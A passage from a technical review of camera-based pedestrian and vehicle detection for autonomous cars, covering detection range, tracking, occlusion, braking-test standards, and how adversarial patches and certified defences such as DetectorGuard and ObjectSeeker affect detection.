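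Older driving datasets also contain few distant objects. *TruckDrive* (2026), which presents motorway recordings, reports that the number of labelled objects in earlier urban datasets drops sharply after 80 m. At 110 km/h, the example car must start to react at almost exactly that distance.

Ewen, Rivkin and colleagues (2026), in *Telescope*, used the TruckDrive images to compare ten detectors at different distances. Their own detector, Telescope, enlarges the part of the image where distant objects are likely to be. The scores below are mAP, averaged over several IoU thresholds:

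| Detector | 0–50 m | 50–150 m | 150–250 m | Beyond 250 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11x | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| UniverseNet | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Telescope | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

Lidar could not reliably measure the farthest objects, so Ewen and colleagues estimated distances from the height of each labelled box and the average height of its class. Within each class, the distance bands are therefore bands of pixel height. Most of the detectors performed poorly on people. Over all distances, Telescope scored 0.45 and the other nine scored between 0.03 and 0.22.

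False detections and badly drawn boxes lower mAP as well as missed objects, so a score of 0.22 does not mean that a detector found 22% of the objects. YOLO11x scored 0.51 over all distances when a box needed an IoU of 0.5 to count, and 0.20 when it needed 0.75. Many of its boxes were therefore on a real object but fitted it loosely. Xiang and Mittal would accept such boxes, so the detectors would score higher by their standard than they do in the table.

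Other recent results show a similar decline. *Foundation4D* (2026) reports an mAP of 52% for its five main classes within 64 m and 11% between 108 and 200 m. *A2RL Vmax* (2026), which tests detectors on recordings of autonomous race cars, also reports a drop in performance at long range, with little or no improvement from recent methods beyond 80 m. The detectors locate the cars they do find to within about 0.1 m at every range. The paper attributes this to the cars all having the same dimensions, which is not true of pedestrians and ordinary traffic.

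Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Characteristics Distance*, directly measure how far away a model can reliably detect an object. For each image, they multiply a detection's IoU by the detector's confidence. They find the farthest distance at which this product exceeds a chosen threshold with a chosen probability, and average that distance over many thresholds and probabilities. On a test track in clear daylight, the average distance for five models that outline objects was 37 to 107 m for a car, but only 6 to 24 m for a dummy pedestrian.

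If those were the distances at which a car first detected a person, only the three best models would be suitable even at 50 km/h. The distances probably understate what a well-prepared system can do, because the models were not trained on images from the track and the average includes strict thresholds that a rough outline cannot meet. Jiang and colleagues recommend low thresholds for emergency braking, where early detection matters more than precision. Still, given the gap between the results for the car and the dummy, a detection range measured for vehicles is a poor guide to the range for pedestrians.

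### How a tracker turns boxes into an object

Jiang and colleagues also show a detector following a car on a highway. Beyond about 70 m, its confidence fluctuates and briefly falls as low as 0.24. If the software discards boxes below 0.4, the box around the car keeps appearing and disappearing. A tracker then has to determine whether these intermittent boxes belong to one object.

A typical tracker predicts where the box around each tracked object will be in the next frame, then tries to match it with a newly detected box. It may require a minimum IoU between the two boxes, often 0.3, or a maximum distance between their positions. A new box without a match becomes a candidate for a new object. To avoid braking for every momentary detection, the tracker confirms a candidate only after several frames. It deletes a confirmed object only after several frames without a match.

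Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, give typical tracker settings. They take Baidu's Apollo driving system to confirm an object after four consecutive frames with a detection and delete it after six without one. For Autoware.AI, an earlier version of Autoware, the numbers are three and five. A tracker from a research paper also needs four frames to confirm an object but keeps it for 40 frames without a detection.

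At ten frames a second, confirming a detection over five frames takes half a second, in which a car at 110 km/h travels 15 m. If that delay is added to the reaction time, the detector must first find the pedestrian at 97 m, where he is 18 pixels tall in the image.

The delay is much longer if the detector finds him only intermittently. If each frame has the same chance p of producing a matching box, and the tracker needs n matches in a row, the average wait in frames is

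(1/pⁿ − 1) / (1 − p)

For five frames in a row, at ten frames a second and 110 km/h, this gives:

| Chance of a matching box per frame | Average wait | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 s | 15 m |
| 90% | 0.7 s | 21 m |
| 70% | 1.7 s | 50 m |
| 50% | 6.2 s | 189 m |

The chance of detection would rise as the car approached, so the last row overstates the problem. Real misses also tend to fall in consecutive frames, and some trackers confirm an object after, say, three matches in five frames. Still, the table shows why a detector that finds a distant pedestrian in half its frames may be of little use to the planner.

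A missed frame therefore matters more before the tracker confirms an object, when a single miss can restart the count. After confirmation, the tracker keeps moving the object along its predicted path, so a miss may have no effect.

### When the box jumps between head and legs

A partial detection helps the tracker only if it matches the boxes before and after it. Suppose the detector finds the pedestrian's upper half in one frame and his lower half in the next. The two boxes don't overlap, so their IoU is 0. If the detector keeps alternating, a tracker that matches by IoU and drops unmatched candidates at once will never confirm him or report him to the planner, even though he has a box on him in every frame. Under Cao and colleagues' measure, an attack that caused this would count as a failure in every frame.

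Once the tracker has confirmed the pedestrian from full boxes, it can match more partial boxes to him. A box around his upper half has an IoU of 0.5 with the predicted full box, which is above the matching threshold of 0.3. A box around only the top quarter has an IoU of 0.25 and counts as another miss.

Small boxes are also harder to track. At 82 m the pedestrian is about 6 pixels wide, and a sideways jump of 4 pixels reduces the IoU between two otherwise identical boxes to 0.21, compared with 0.61 at 30 m.

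A more lenient tracker would match the two halves, but the software may then treat the jump between them as movement. If it calculates distance from the point where the box meets the road, the upper half puts the pedestrian at 219 m and the lower half at 82 m, as if he had come 137 m closer in a tenth of a second. Most trackers blend each measurement with a prediction, and many would reject this measurement as impossible. But if the tracker kept even 1% of the apparent speed, he would seem to be moving towards the car at 14 m/s. A jump from the lower half to the upper would make him seem to be moving away at that speed, and the time to collision calculated at 82 m would rise from 2.7 to 4.9 s.

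With lidar, the measured distance hardly changes when the detected part switches from a pedestrian's head to his legs. But a switch from his left side to his right moves the centre of the box by 25 cm, which over one 0.1-second frame looks like a sideways speed of 2.5 m/s. If the detector then misses him for six frames and the tracker uses that speed, his predicted position will move 1.5 m to the side, perhaps out of the lane.

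Some sensors avoid the false speed. *AevaScenes* (2026) describes recordings from a type of lidar that measures how fast each point is approaching or receding, so the software does not have to infer this from the movement of a box. Objects 200 to 400 m away still had 13 to 15 points on average. The sensor does not measure speed across its line of sight, so a sideways jump in the box could still mislead the tracker.

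### Why missed frames often left the driving unchanged

Wang and colleagues tested whether hiding an object, mainly a stop sign, from the detector also changes what the car does. They filmed attacked and unattacked signs on a real road and measured how often four detectors found them at distances from 4 to 45 m. They then used a driving simulator in which a tracker, a planner and a controller drove the car at 25 to 35 mph (40 to 56 km/h), and randomly deleted detections of the sign to match the measured rates.

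None of the five attacks, which came from earlier research, made the car run the stop sign in any of the ten runs at each speed, even though the most effective one hid the sign from its detector 71% of the time on average.

The average was misleading because it gave equal weight to nine distance bands. In the five bands beyond 20 m, YOLOv2 didn't detect the sign even without the attack, so the attack had no detection to prevent. Closer in, where the car still had time to stop, the attacks often failed. Under one attack, YOLOv3 still had a detection rate of 90% between 15 and 20 m, just before a car traveling at 30 mph had to brake for the sign. If misses are independent, the chance of six in a row at that rate is about one in a million, so the tracker kept the sign.

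Wang and colleagues therefore define a critical range of distances, from where the detector can first find the object down to the car's braking distance. A detection any closer comes too late for the car to stop. The range shrinks as speed rises. If the example car's detector first finds pedestrians at 80 m, the car has no critical range at 110 km/h and cannot avoid a collision by braking, with or without an attack.

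After the researchers adapted the attacks to the whole driving system, the car ran the stop sign in about 70% of runs on average, up from 0%. This average covers only cases in which the car always stopped when it wasn't attacked. With YOLOv5, the adapted attack's success rate rose with speed, from 10% of runs at 25 mph to 80% at 30 mph and 100% at 35 mph.

The original result of 0% also depended on the settings. In another test at 35 mph with one of the earlier attacks, the car always stopped if it could brake at 6 m/s². With gentler braking of 3.4 m/s², it ran the sign in two of ten runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in five of ten with Autoware.AI's. Ten runs are too few to compare the trackers, but the effect of braking is expected because a car that brakes gently has to start braking earlier, when the sign still looks small.

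Pedestrians were less safe than stop signs in these tests. An earlier attack led to a collision in 47% of runs on average, and Wang and colleagues' adapted version raised this to 82%. The collision rate with the earlier attack rose with speed, from 7% at 25 mph to 53% at 30 mph and 80% at 35 mph. Wang and colleagues give no collision rate for an unattacked car in this test, so some of these collisions might have happened anyway.

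The study therefore suggests that isolated misses may be harmless once the tracker has confirmed an object, but a run of misses at the wrong distance is not. Cao and colleagues' patch kept a pedestrian continuously undetected for 2.3 s, or 23 frames at ten frames a second. Apollo's tracker would have deleted the pedestrian after six missed frames, while the research tracker that allows 40 would have kept him.

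The same reasoning also weakens the claim that any partial detection is enough. A tracker that ignores a few missing boxes may also ignore a few boxes on a person it hasn't yet confirmed. Xiang and Mittal's argument holds only if the partial boxes appear within the critical range, in enough frames, and in positions consistent enough for the tracker to connect them.

Wang and colleagues' simulation cannot show how often that happens, because it never gave the tracker a partial box. It either kept the simulator's correct detection or removed it. It also deleted frames at random, which spreads the misses evenly. If real misses come in groups, a tracker will lose objects more often than the simulation suggests.

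### Later tests with pedestrians and vehicles

*AdROD* (2026) repeated the stop-sign test in another simulator, using an attack adapted from the 2023 study. The rate of missed stops depended mainly on the car's speed and less on the detector's frame rate, which suggests that a faster computer alone would not make up for driving too fast for what the camera can see.

Research on pedestrians has since shown that detection errors must persist to affect the car. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) tried to make a simulated car stop for a stop sign that wasn't there. A pattern carried by one pedestrian misled the detector, but the car did not stop in any of ten runs. Two people standing still also failed to make it stop. When two people moved along with the car, keeping the false sign in view for longer, the car stopped in up to half of the runs.

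That study is about needless stops, not hidden pedestrians, but a car that ignores a false stop sign because it appears too briefly may ignore a real pedestrian for the same reason.

An error in a vehicle's reported position can be dangerous even if the car detects the vehicle continuously. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) studied simulated cars that share sensor data. A stopped vehicle stuck slightly into the car's lane, and false data shifted its reported position out of the lane. In four of ten runs the car braked late, and the time to collision fell from 2.6 s to less than 1.5 s. In the worst case, the car was still travelling at 22 km/h when the time to collision was 0.1 s.

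This resembles partial detection more than a missed frame does. If a box left out the part of the vehicle that was in the lane, the planner could drive on for the same reason. The tracker would not correct the error, because a box that leaves out the same part in every frame matches the tracker's prediction.

All of this assumes a car with a separate tracker. An end-to-end model may combine frames differently, and it has no fixed number of frames after which it confirms or deletes an object. *AD²* (2026) notes that there is very little research on how such models withstand attacks when each driving decision affects what the car sees next. It is harder to say how many partial detections are enough for those cars.

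## Objects hidden behind other objects

A detector may box only half of a pedestrian who is in full view because it has drawn the box badly. It may also box only half of a pedestrian standing behind a parked car, because the car hides his legs and the detector has boxed everything visible. Both count as partial detection, and both have a coverage of 0.5 against a ground-truth box around the whole body.

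A detection box that leaves out part of a pedestrian is riskier when the pedestrian is in full view, because the missing part may be in the car's way. When an obstacle hides the missing part, a car driving straight towards that part would reach the obstacle first. This holds only until the car passes the obstacle or the pedestrian walks out from behind it.

### Visible-part boxes and full-body boxes

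A visible-part box surrounds only what the camera sees of a person. A full-body box also takes in the space where the hidden part should be. KITTI and CityPersons label pedestrians with full-body boxes, so a visible-part box around a half-hidden person fails a containment test even if it fits the visible part perfectly. (Cheng and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting their definition to pedestrians in plain view.)

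A full-body label is partly a guess. *The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability* (Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues, 2022) describes how the CityPersons annotators drew a line from the top of the head to the point between the feet, estimating the position of either end if they couldn't see it. The label is a box around that line, 41% as wide as it is tall.

Detectors learn from labelled examples to guess the full extent of a partly hidden object. Ott, Everingham and Matas (2013) observed that existing detectors drew boxes that "hallucinate" the hidden parts, without reporting which parts were visible. In *Bi-box Regression for Pedestrian Detection and Occlusion Estimation* (2018), Zhou and Yuan trained a network to draw two boxes, one around the whole pedestrian and one around the visible part.

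The network starts from a rough candidate box and predicts how far to move and stretch it. In the vertical direction, it learns two numbers for the full-body box:

shift = (centre of full-body box − centre of candidate) / height of candidate

stretch = ln(height of full-body box / height of candidate)

Suppose a parked car hides the legs of the pedestrian 30 m away, and the candidate fits his upper half, which is 29 pixels tall. The network should predict a shift of 0.5, which moves the centre down to his waist, and a stretch of ln 2, or 0.69, which doubles the height. It can learn from examples how tall a whole body usually is when the head and shoulders are that size. A second branch predicts the visible-part box in the same way.

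Zhou and Yuan also changed which candidates the network learned from. The standard rule accepted any candidate whose IoU with the full-body label was at least 0.5, even if it contained little of the visible part. Their rule also required the candidate to cover at least half of the visible part. For pedestrians in the Caltech dataset who were 36–80% hidden, the new rule cut the miss rate from 49.4% to 46.1%. Adding the second branch and combining the two branches' confidence scores cut it to 43.9%. Each miss rate is an average over nine settings, which allow from 0.01 to 1 false detections per image.

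More recent work infers whole objects in three dimensions. *AmodalBox* (2026) describes software that labels training data automatically, using typical object shapes to extend a box beyond the visible lidar points. This helped most with buses, trailers and construction vehicles, where a box around the visible points can be much too small. But for pedestrians with few lidar points, fitting the box tightly to those points instead of extending it worked better, raising the average precision for pedestrians from 46.7% to 62.0%.

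If the car's software estimates distance from the height of the box, it needs a box around the full body, including the hidden part. In *Occlusion for Free*, the predicted full-body boxes in KITTI images usually had the right height, even for largely hidden people. But 15% of the boxes around largely hidden people were more than 10% too short, compared with 1% of those around people in full view. A box that is 10% too short makes a pedestrian 30 m away appear to be about 33 m away.

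With lidar or a depth map, the visible-part box is safer, because a full-body box also contains the obstacle in front. For one half-hidden pedestrian in the same study, the distance estimated from the height of the box was 20.8 m, but the nearest surface inside the box was 13.6 m away and belonged to the object in front. Underestimating the distance this way makes the car brake early, but it can also lead the software to attach the pedestrian to a parked car and predict that he will stay still.

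*Occlusion for Free* turns this disagreement into a warning that someone is partly hidden. Given one heavily hidden pedestrian and one in full view, the method correctly identifies which is more hidden about 91% of the time, without training on occlusion labels. A planner could respond to the warning by leaving more room. But the method works only for people the detector has already found, and the whole pipeline took about six seconds per image on a laptop processor.

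### How often detectors find partly hidden people

Ott and colleagues explain why hiding part of an object can make a detector miss it altogether. A trained detector often relies on a few characteristic parts of an object, such as a car's wheels. If something covers them, the detector loses that evidence, and the covering object may count as evidence that no car is there.

To measure the effect on pedestrians, Gilroy and colleagues collected 724 images showing 820 people, from fully visible to 99% hidden. Some people stood behind real obstacles, and the researchers added artificial ones in front of others. Software located points such as shoulders and knees, checked which were visible, and added up the visible body parts using a version of the "rule of nines", which doctors use to estimate the area of a burn. This gives the percentage of each person that is visible, whereas in most datasets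 annotators judge visibility by eye and sort people into two or three broad categories.

One study tested seven detectors: Faster R-CNN, Mask R-CNN, R-FCN, SSD, SSDlite, RetinaNet and CenterNet. In general, the share of people they found began to fall clearly once more than half of the body was hidden. RetinaNet's share began to fall when about 30% was hidden. SSD and SSDlite still found most people when 60% was hidden, but they produced roughly a hundred times as many false detections as Faster R-CNN. In one image with a single half-hidden person, SSD drew 84 boxes, of which one was correct.

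Some of the decline may come from the scoring. All seven detectors were trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs whose labels surround the visible part of an object. If the test's labels surround the full body, a box that fits the visible part perfectly will have an IoU below 0.5 when more than half of the labelled area is hidden. It would then count as a miss, though Xiang and Mittal would accept it.

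Gilroy and colleagues also compared people whose heads were visible with people whose heads were hidden. Three detectors got worse in both groups as more of the person was hidden, so a visible head didn't prevent misses.

Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, examined more body parts and far more people: 194,909 pedestrians in street images from 31 European cities. They ran eight detectors and compared the miss rate when a joint was visible with the rate when it was hidden. On average, with a confidence threshold of 0.25, a hidden joint raised the miss rate by:

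| Hidden part | Increase in miss rate |
|---|---|
| Hip, knee or ankle | 21.1 percentage points |
| Shoulder, elbow or wrist | 12.2 percentage points |
| Eye, ear or nose | 4.7 percentage points |

A parked car that hides someone's knees usually hides the ankles too, so a hidden leg joint tends to mean that much of the body is hidden. The result therefore doesn't prove that detectors need to see legs in particular. The head figure is probably too low, because the study also counts an eye as hidden when the person is facing away, which needn't mean that anything is blocking the body. Still, the result suggests a higher risk for people who step out between parked cars, since a bonnet hides the lower body first. The miss rate was also 3 percentage points higher for people seen from the side, as most are when they cross a road, than for people facing the car.

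The effect of occlusion varied widely between detectors. A hidden lower-body joint raised the miss rate by about 6 points for Cascade R-CNN, which was trained on pedestrians, and by about 31 points for YOLOv12-X, a general-purpose model.

On KITTI, the detector in *Occlusion for Free* missed 3% of fully visible pedestrians, 10% of partly hidden ones and 27% of largely hidden ones. Covering parts of the training images, a common remedy, improved the score for the hardest KITTI cases by 4 points but did not help on CityPersons. *DensePed-Lite* (2026) reports that its small crowd detector's gains come mainly from detecting occluded people, but it bases this on example images.

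Results for "heavy occlusion" are hard to compare because papers define it differently, even on the same dataset. For CityPersons, *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* includes everyone less than 65% visible, while Zhou and Yuan exclude people less than 20% visible. Someone who shows only a head and one shoulder above a car may count in one test and not in the other. In the first paper's 2022 survey, the best detector had an average miss rate of 32.6% for people less than 65% visible, compared with 8.7% on the test that researchers usually report, which excludes them. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* shows that the usual test can even leave out a person standing directly in front of the car.

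### When the visible part appears too late

Even a detector that never missed a visible hand or foot could not prevent every collision. Suppose a child walks out from behind a parked van 12 m ahead of the car. The car will pass 1 m from the van, and the child walks at 1.4 m/s, so she is in the car's path after about 0.7 s. As before, the car takes 0.5 s to react and brakes at 7 m/s².

At 30 km/h (8.3 m/s), the car travels 4.2 m before the brakes act and 5.0 m while braking. It stops after 9.1 m, 2.9 m short of the pedestrian. At 50 km/h, it needs 20.7 m to stop. It is 5.1 m from her when the brakes act, and it hits her at about 40 km/h. The car can stop in time only if it is travelling at about 36 km/h or less.

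These results assume that the detector boxes the first visible part of the child immediately and that the car acts on that box. Delays change them:

| When the car starts to react | At 30 km/h | At 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| At the first visible part | Stops 2.9 m short | Hits her at 40 km/h |
| When her whole body is visible, 0.36 s later | Hits her at 4 km/h | Hits her at 50 km/h |
| After the tracker has confirmed her, 0.5 s later | Hits her at 15 km/h | Hits her at 50 km/h |

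The middle row is for a pedestrian who measures half a metre from front to back in mid-stride. At 30 km/h, the car's delay can be at most 0.34 s, or three frames at ten frames a second.

This case best supports Xiang and Mittal's view. At 30 km/h, a box around the child's leading arm and leg is enough to save her if the car brakes for it at once, and a system that waited for the rest of her to appear would hit her. Her visible part is also the part nearest the car's path, so Deng and colleagues' measure would penalize such a box only slightly. At 50 km/h, the car would still hit her at 40 km/h even if the detector drew a perfect full-body box in every frame from the moment she appeared.

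The lower speed is safe only on a road with good grip. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* assumes a friction coefficient of 0.3 when it calculates braking distances, which limits deceleration to 2.9 m/s². With that grip, the car would need 16 m to stop from 30 km/h and would hit the child at about 17 km/h.

### Slowing down before anyone is visible

A careful driver slows down beside a parked van because a child might be behind it. Software can do the same if the planner treats the hidden area as possibly occupied. For a person who might step out at distance d, the highest speed from which the car can stop is

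v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − at

where t is the reaction time and a the deceleration. With the example's values, this gives 36 km/h for a person 12 m ahead, 23 km/h at 6 m and 14 km/h at 3 m. A car that wanted to be able to stop for anyone at any moment would have to slow to a crawl beside every parked van. Practical planners therefore make assumptions about how likely a hidden person is, or how fast one could reach the car's path.

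*Pedestrian Collision Avoidance System for Scenarios with Occlusions* (2019) takes the first approach. Its planner first treats every hidden position behind an obstacle as equally likely to contain a pedestrian. When the sensors detect someone, the planner raises the probability that a pedestrian is there and plans again. In a simulated crossing, a separate emergency brake then stops the car, and the pedestrian walks on. The study also includes a run with an obstacle but no pedestrian, which is a useful check that the planner doesn't avoid collisions just by stopping beside every obstacle.

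*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) describes a planner with two policies. The "hope" policy is based on visible vehicles keeping their speed. The other is a fallback, which brakes as hard as possible after one planning cycle of 0.2 s. The paper tests three versions of the planner, including one that considers only visible vehicles, on a simulated road over a crest, where the car can see less of the road ahead as it nears the top. The proposed version slowed down before the crest, early enough that its safety filter, a backup that can override the plan, did not need to intervene. Because this was a simulation with vehicles, it shows how the method works but not how many children it would save.

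Slowing down in advance delays the car, and *OnCue* (2026) gives an idea of how much. One of its simulated drivers brakes at up to 5 m/s² for hazards it imagines near parked vehicles and crossing lanes. For a fair comparison, a driver that was simply slow needed its target speed cut to 30% of normal to cover the same distance in four seconds when no hazard was present. Passengers might not accept such slow progress on a street lined with parked cars. A small robot car slowed less in *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), going from about 0.5 to 0.3 m/s at a junction with a blocked view.

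End-to-end models have no separate planner where a designer could add such a rule, but they can learn from examples. The simulated driver in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) slows before a hidden spot and brakes if a pedestrian comes out. Each scene has a second version in which nobody appears, and the driver approaches in exactly the same way in both. A model trained on these pairs should learn to slow down before a hidden spot whether or not a pedestrian appears.

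This kind of planning also depends on a complete box, but around the van rather than the child. If the detector boxes only the rear half of the van, a planner that relies on the box may treat the road beside the front half as visible and therefore not slow down for someone hidden there.

### What official braking tests require

Regulators test automatic braking with dummies, and one standard test resembles the case of the child and the van. In May 2024 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, adopted Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, which requires new light vehicles to have automatic emergency braking that responds to pedestrians. According to AftermarketNews' *NHTSA Issues New Standard for Automatic Emergency Braking*, the brakes must engage automatically at any forward speed above 6.2 mph (10 km/h) when a collision with a pedestrian or the vehicle ahead is imminent.

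In the obstructed test, a child dummy moves out from behind parked vehicles at 5 km/h while the car approaches at 10 to 50 km/h. The car passes if it doesn't touch the dummy. An amendment in the Federal Register, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), corrected an error in this scenario.

The standard may not take effect in this form. Carmakers have until 1 September 2029 to comply, but their trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, has asked a federal court to review the standard. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, April 2026) said that the lawsuit and a freeze by the Trump administration had left the industry uncertain about the standard.

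Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for European buyers but is not a regulator, also tests cars with a child dummy that runs out at 5 km/h from behind parked cars. Its protocols have allowed a car to earn some points even if it hits the dummy, as long as it has slowed down.

A car can pass such a test and still hit the child in the worked example. If a car 1.8 m wide passes the parked vehicles with a gap of 1 m, the dummy has to travel 1.9 m in view to meet the middle of the car, which takes about 1.4 s. At 50 km/h, the car is 19 m away when the dummy appears, compared with 12 m for the child. With the reaction time and deceleration that Bansal and colleagues assume, the car can stop in 14 m, which is soon enough to avoid the dummy but not the child.

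To support PASR, Cao and colleagues cite FMVSS 127, Euro NCAP's pedestrian tests and UN Regulation 127 as rules that allow no failure to detect a pedestrian. UN Regulation 127 is the wrong rule to cite, because it limits the injuries a car's front may cause when it strikes a pedestrian and does not test detection. The UN rule on emergency braking is Regulation 152, which *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) lists among its references. Euro NCAP gives partial credit, which doesn't fit the claim of zero tolerance either.

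FMVSS 127 prohibits contact in its tests, but the tests assess how the car behaves, not how accurately it draws bounding boxes. A car that boxed only the dummy's hand would pass if it stopped in time, while one that boxed the whole dummy as soon as it appeared would fail if it braked too late, even though PASR would count the dummy as detected. The standard therefore gives Cao and colleagues a reason to care about every missed pedestrian, but no reason to assume that a car will stop whenever one of its boxes touches a pedestrian.

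## Adversarial patches that cover much of an object

A parked car that hides a pedestrian's legs leaves the detector with less evidence. A printed patch on his jacket does too, but it also changes how the detector processes the parts of him that are still visible. The patch can make a detector miss him even when his head, arms and legs are in full view. A rucksack of the same size held in front of his chest would rarely do that, since in Gilroy and colleagues' tests most detectors got clearly worse only once an obstacle hid more than half of the body.

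Unlike an ordinary obstacle, an adversarial patch can hide an object from a detector without being in front of it. The detector first turns the image into a grid of features, and each feature depends on a region of the image called its receptive field. In ResNet-50, a common network, this region measures 483 × 483 pixels, according to Xiang and Mittal. That is larger than the 416 × 416 images on which they tested their defence, so a patch anywhere in the image could influence nearly every feature. Some of the attacks they cite hid an object with a patch far away from it.

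The two certified defences, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, limit how much of the computation a patch can affect. DetectorGuard uses a network with small receptive fields, while ObjectSeeker masks large parts of the image before passing it to an ordinary detector.

### How DetectorGuard decides to raise an alert

DetectorGuard processes an image in four steps:

1. At each point of its coarse map, a network scores how strongly a region of 33 × 33 pixels suggests each class of object. It sets negative scores to zero, so a patch can erase evidence for an object but can't outweigh evidence from elsewhere.
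2. A window of 8 × 8 points slides over the map and adds up the scores inside it.
3. Each point receives the totals of all the windows that contain it. DetectorGuard marks the point if its highest total for any object class exceeds a threshold, and then ignores which class it was.
4. DetectorGuard erases the marks inside the ordinary detector's boxes. If at least 24 of the remaining marks lie within three steps of a single point, it raises an alert. Otherwise it outputs the boxes.

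If the ordinary detector finds an object that the map misses, DetectorGuard keeps the detector's box. The map can therefore miss many objects without making the system much worse in normal use. On KITTI, adding DetectorGuard lowered the average precision of YOLOv4 only from 93.1% to 92.4%. But DetectorGuard does not protect an object that the map misses, because an attacker then has to fool only the ordinary detector.

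To certify an object, Xiang and Mittal consider every position the patch could take. For each one, they set every score the patch could affect to zero and check whether a large enough cluster of marks remains inside the object's box. If one remains in every case, no pattern printed on the patch can remove it, so the object is certified.

They tested this on 500 images from each dataset with a patch of 32 × 32 pixels. To separate the map's weaknesses from those of the ordinary detector, they also simulated a detector that makes no mistakes until someone attacks it. With that detector, these shares of objects were certifiably safe from hiding:

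| Position of the patch | KITTI | PASCAL VOC |
|---|---|---|
| Far from the object | 31.6% | 28.6% |
| Close to it | 11.0% | 20.7% |
| Over it | 2.1% | 8.3% |

(Another table in the paper gives 32.0% and 11.1% for the first two KITTI results.)

Even with the patch far away, more than two-thirds of the objects had no certificate, mainly because the map misses many objects even without an attack. The patch is very unlikely to be the cause, since it affects none of the map near the object, and changing its size made little difference.

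An object without a certificate may still be hard to hide, because the proof assumes that the attacker can choose the worst position and set every pixel of the patch at will. An attacker with a printed patch can't do this under changing light.

### Why small objects are hard to protect

Much of the fall from 31.6% to 2.1% on KITTI is due to how small its objects are relative to the patch. The patch covers 0.6% of the image, which makes it larger than 44.6% of the objects in KITTI but only 15.2% of those in VOC. About three-quarters of KITTI's objects are smaller than 64 × 64 pixels, so the patch can cover at least a quarter of the area of each.

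Xiang and Mittal point out that certified recall is higher for larger objects. They take this as a sign that the defence could be useful in practice, since missing a big, nearby object is much more serious than missing a small, distant one. The argument is weaker for pedestrians than for cars, because the pedestrian in our example still counts as a small object at the last moment when the car can react and stop in time. At 50 km/h, he is then about 21 m away and 84 pixels tall. DetectorGuard shrinks KITTI images to about 60% of their original width and height. If it shrank the example camera's images by the same proportion, he would be about 51 pixels tall and 15 wide, with a smaller area than the patch.

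In another respect the test is too harsh. A patch that looks 32 pixels wide in the shrunken image would have to be about 1.1 m wide at 21 m from the car, and few people carry anything that large. A pattern 40 cm wide would appear only about 12 pixels wide at that distance.

But a smaller patch doesn't help DetectorGuard much. When Xiang and Mittal reduced the patch to 8 × 8 pixels, certified recall rose by only 2.0 percentage points for patches close to the object and 2.8 points for patches over it. The number of map points that a patch can corrupt in each direction is

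(patch width + receptive field width − 1) / spacing of the points

rounded up. With points 8 pixels apart, this is (32 + 33 − 1) / 8 = 8 for the larger patch and (8 + 33 − 1) / 8 = 5 for the smaller one. The smaller patch has one-sixteenth of the area but can still corrupt 25 points instead of 64. The same formula explains why a patch beside an object does damage, since many of the points that take in the object also take in the patch.

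### How ObjectSeeker finds what the patch leaves visible

ObjectSeeker avoids the weak map by running an ordinary detector on the original image and on 120 copies, each with everything on one side of a line hidden. It can be used without knowing the patch's size, shape or position, because any patch of reasonable size is completely hidden in some of the copies.

ObjectSeeker removes boxes that duplicate those from the original image, then groups the rest. It puts two boxes in the same group if at least 90% of one lies inside the other, and merges each group into one box that covers all of them. The planner receives the merged boxes and those from the original image.

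Suppose the patch is at the pedestrian's waist. When ObjectSeeker masks everything from the patch downward, the detector may box his head and shoulders, and when it masks everything from the patch upward, the detector may box his legs. These boxes don't overlap, so ObjectSeeker will not merge them unless a third box connects them. The planner may then receive two short objects, one above the other.

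ObjectSeeker certifies an object if, for every position of the patch, it finds a box M on an image without any patch pixels that satisfies

(0.6 × area(M) − area of M outside G) / area(G) > T

where G is the ground-truth box and T is the coverage required. For example, let G have an area of 1, and suppose the detector boxes the pedestrian's legs with a box of area 0.5. Of this, 0.4 lies inside G and 0.1 covers the road beside him. The formula gives 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.2, so he counts as protected for any T below 0.2.

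The subtraction allows for the worst case when ObjectSeeker removes duplicate boxes. ObjectSeeker discards the box around the pedestrian's legs only if another box covers more than 60% of it, an area of 0.3. The attacker may have influenced the other box to include all 0.1 of the road inside the leg box, but the other box must still cover more than 0.2 of the pedestrian.

A detection box with coverage of 0.2 may be of little use to a car with a single camera. If the box covers only the top or bottom fifth of a pedestrian 30 m away, software that calculates distance from the box's height will place him 150 m away. A car with lidar may still get his distance right.

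### Certified recall and the required coverage

Xiang and colleagues compared the two defences using the same detector, YOLOR, and a larger patch that takes up 1% of the image. These are the shares of objects certified at T = 0, where any overlap is enough:

| Position of the patch | KITTI, ObjectSeeker | KITTI, DetectorGuard | VOC, ObjectSeeker | VOC, DetectorGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far from the object | 82.3% | 24.2% | 58.9% | 32.7% |
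| Close to it | 48.9% | 8.3% | 46.7% | 25.1% |
| Over it | 10.3% | 0.7% | 18.0% | 12.0% |

ObjectSeeker does much better, although its certificate also requires the right class label and DetectorGuard's doesn't. Its result of 82.3% also shows how lenient T = 0 is. ObjectSeeker certified more objects under attack than the detector correctly found in unattacked images, where the researchers had set it to find 80% of objects with an IoU above 0.5.

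The results for patches over the object matter most if the attacker can choose where to put the patch. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, certified recall against a patch anywhere in the image was the same as against a patch over the object. On KITTI, both were 10.3%.

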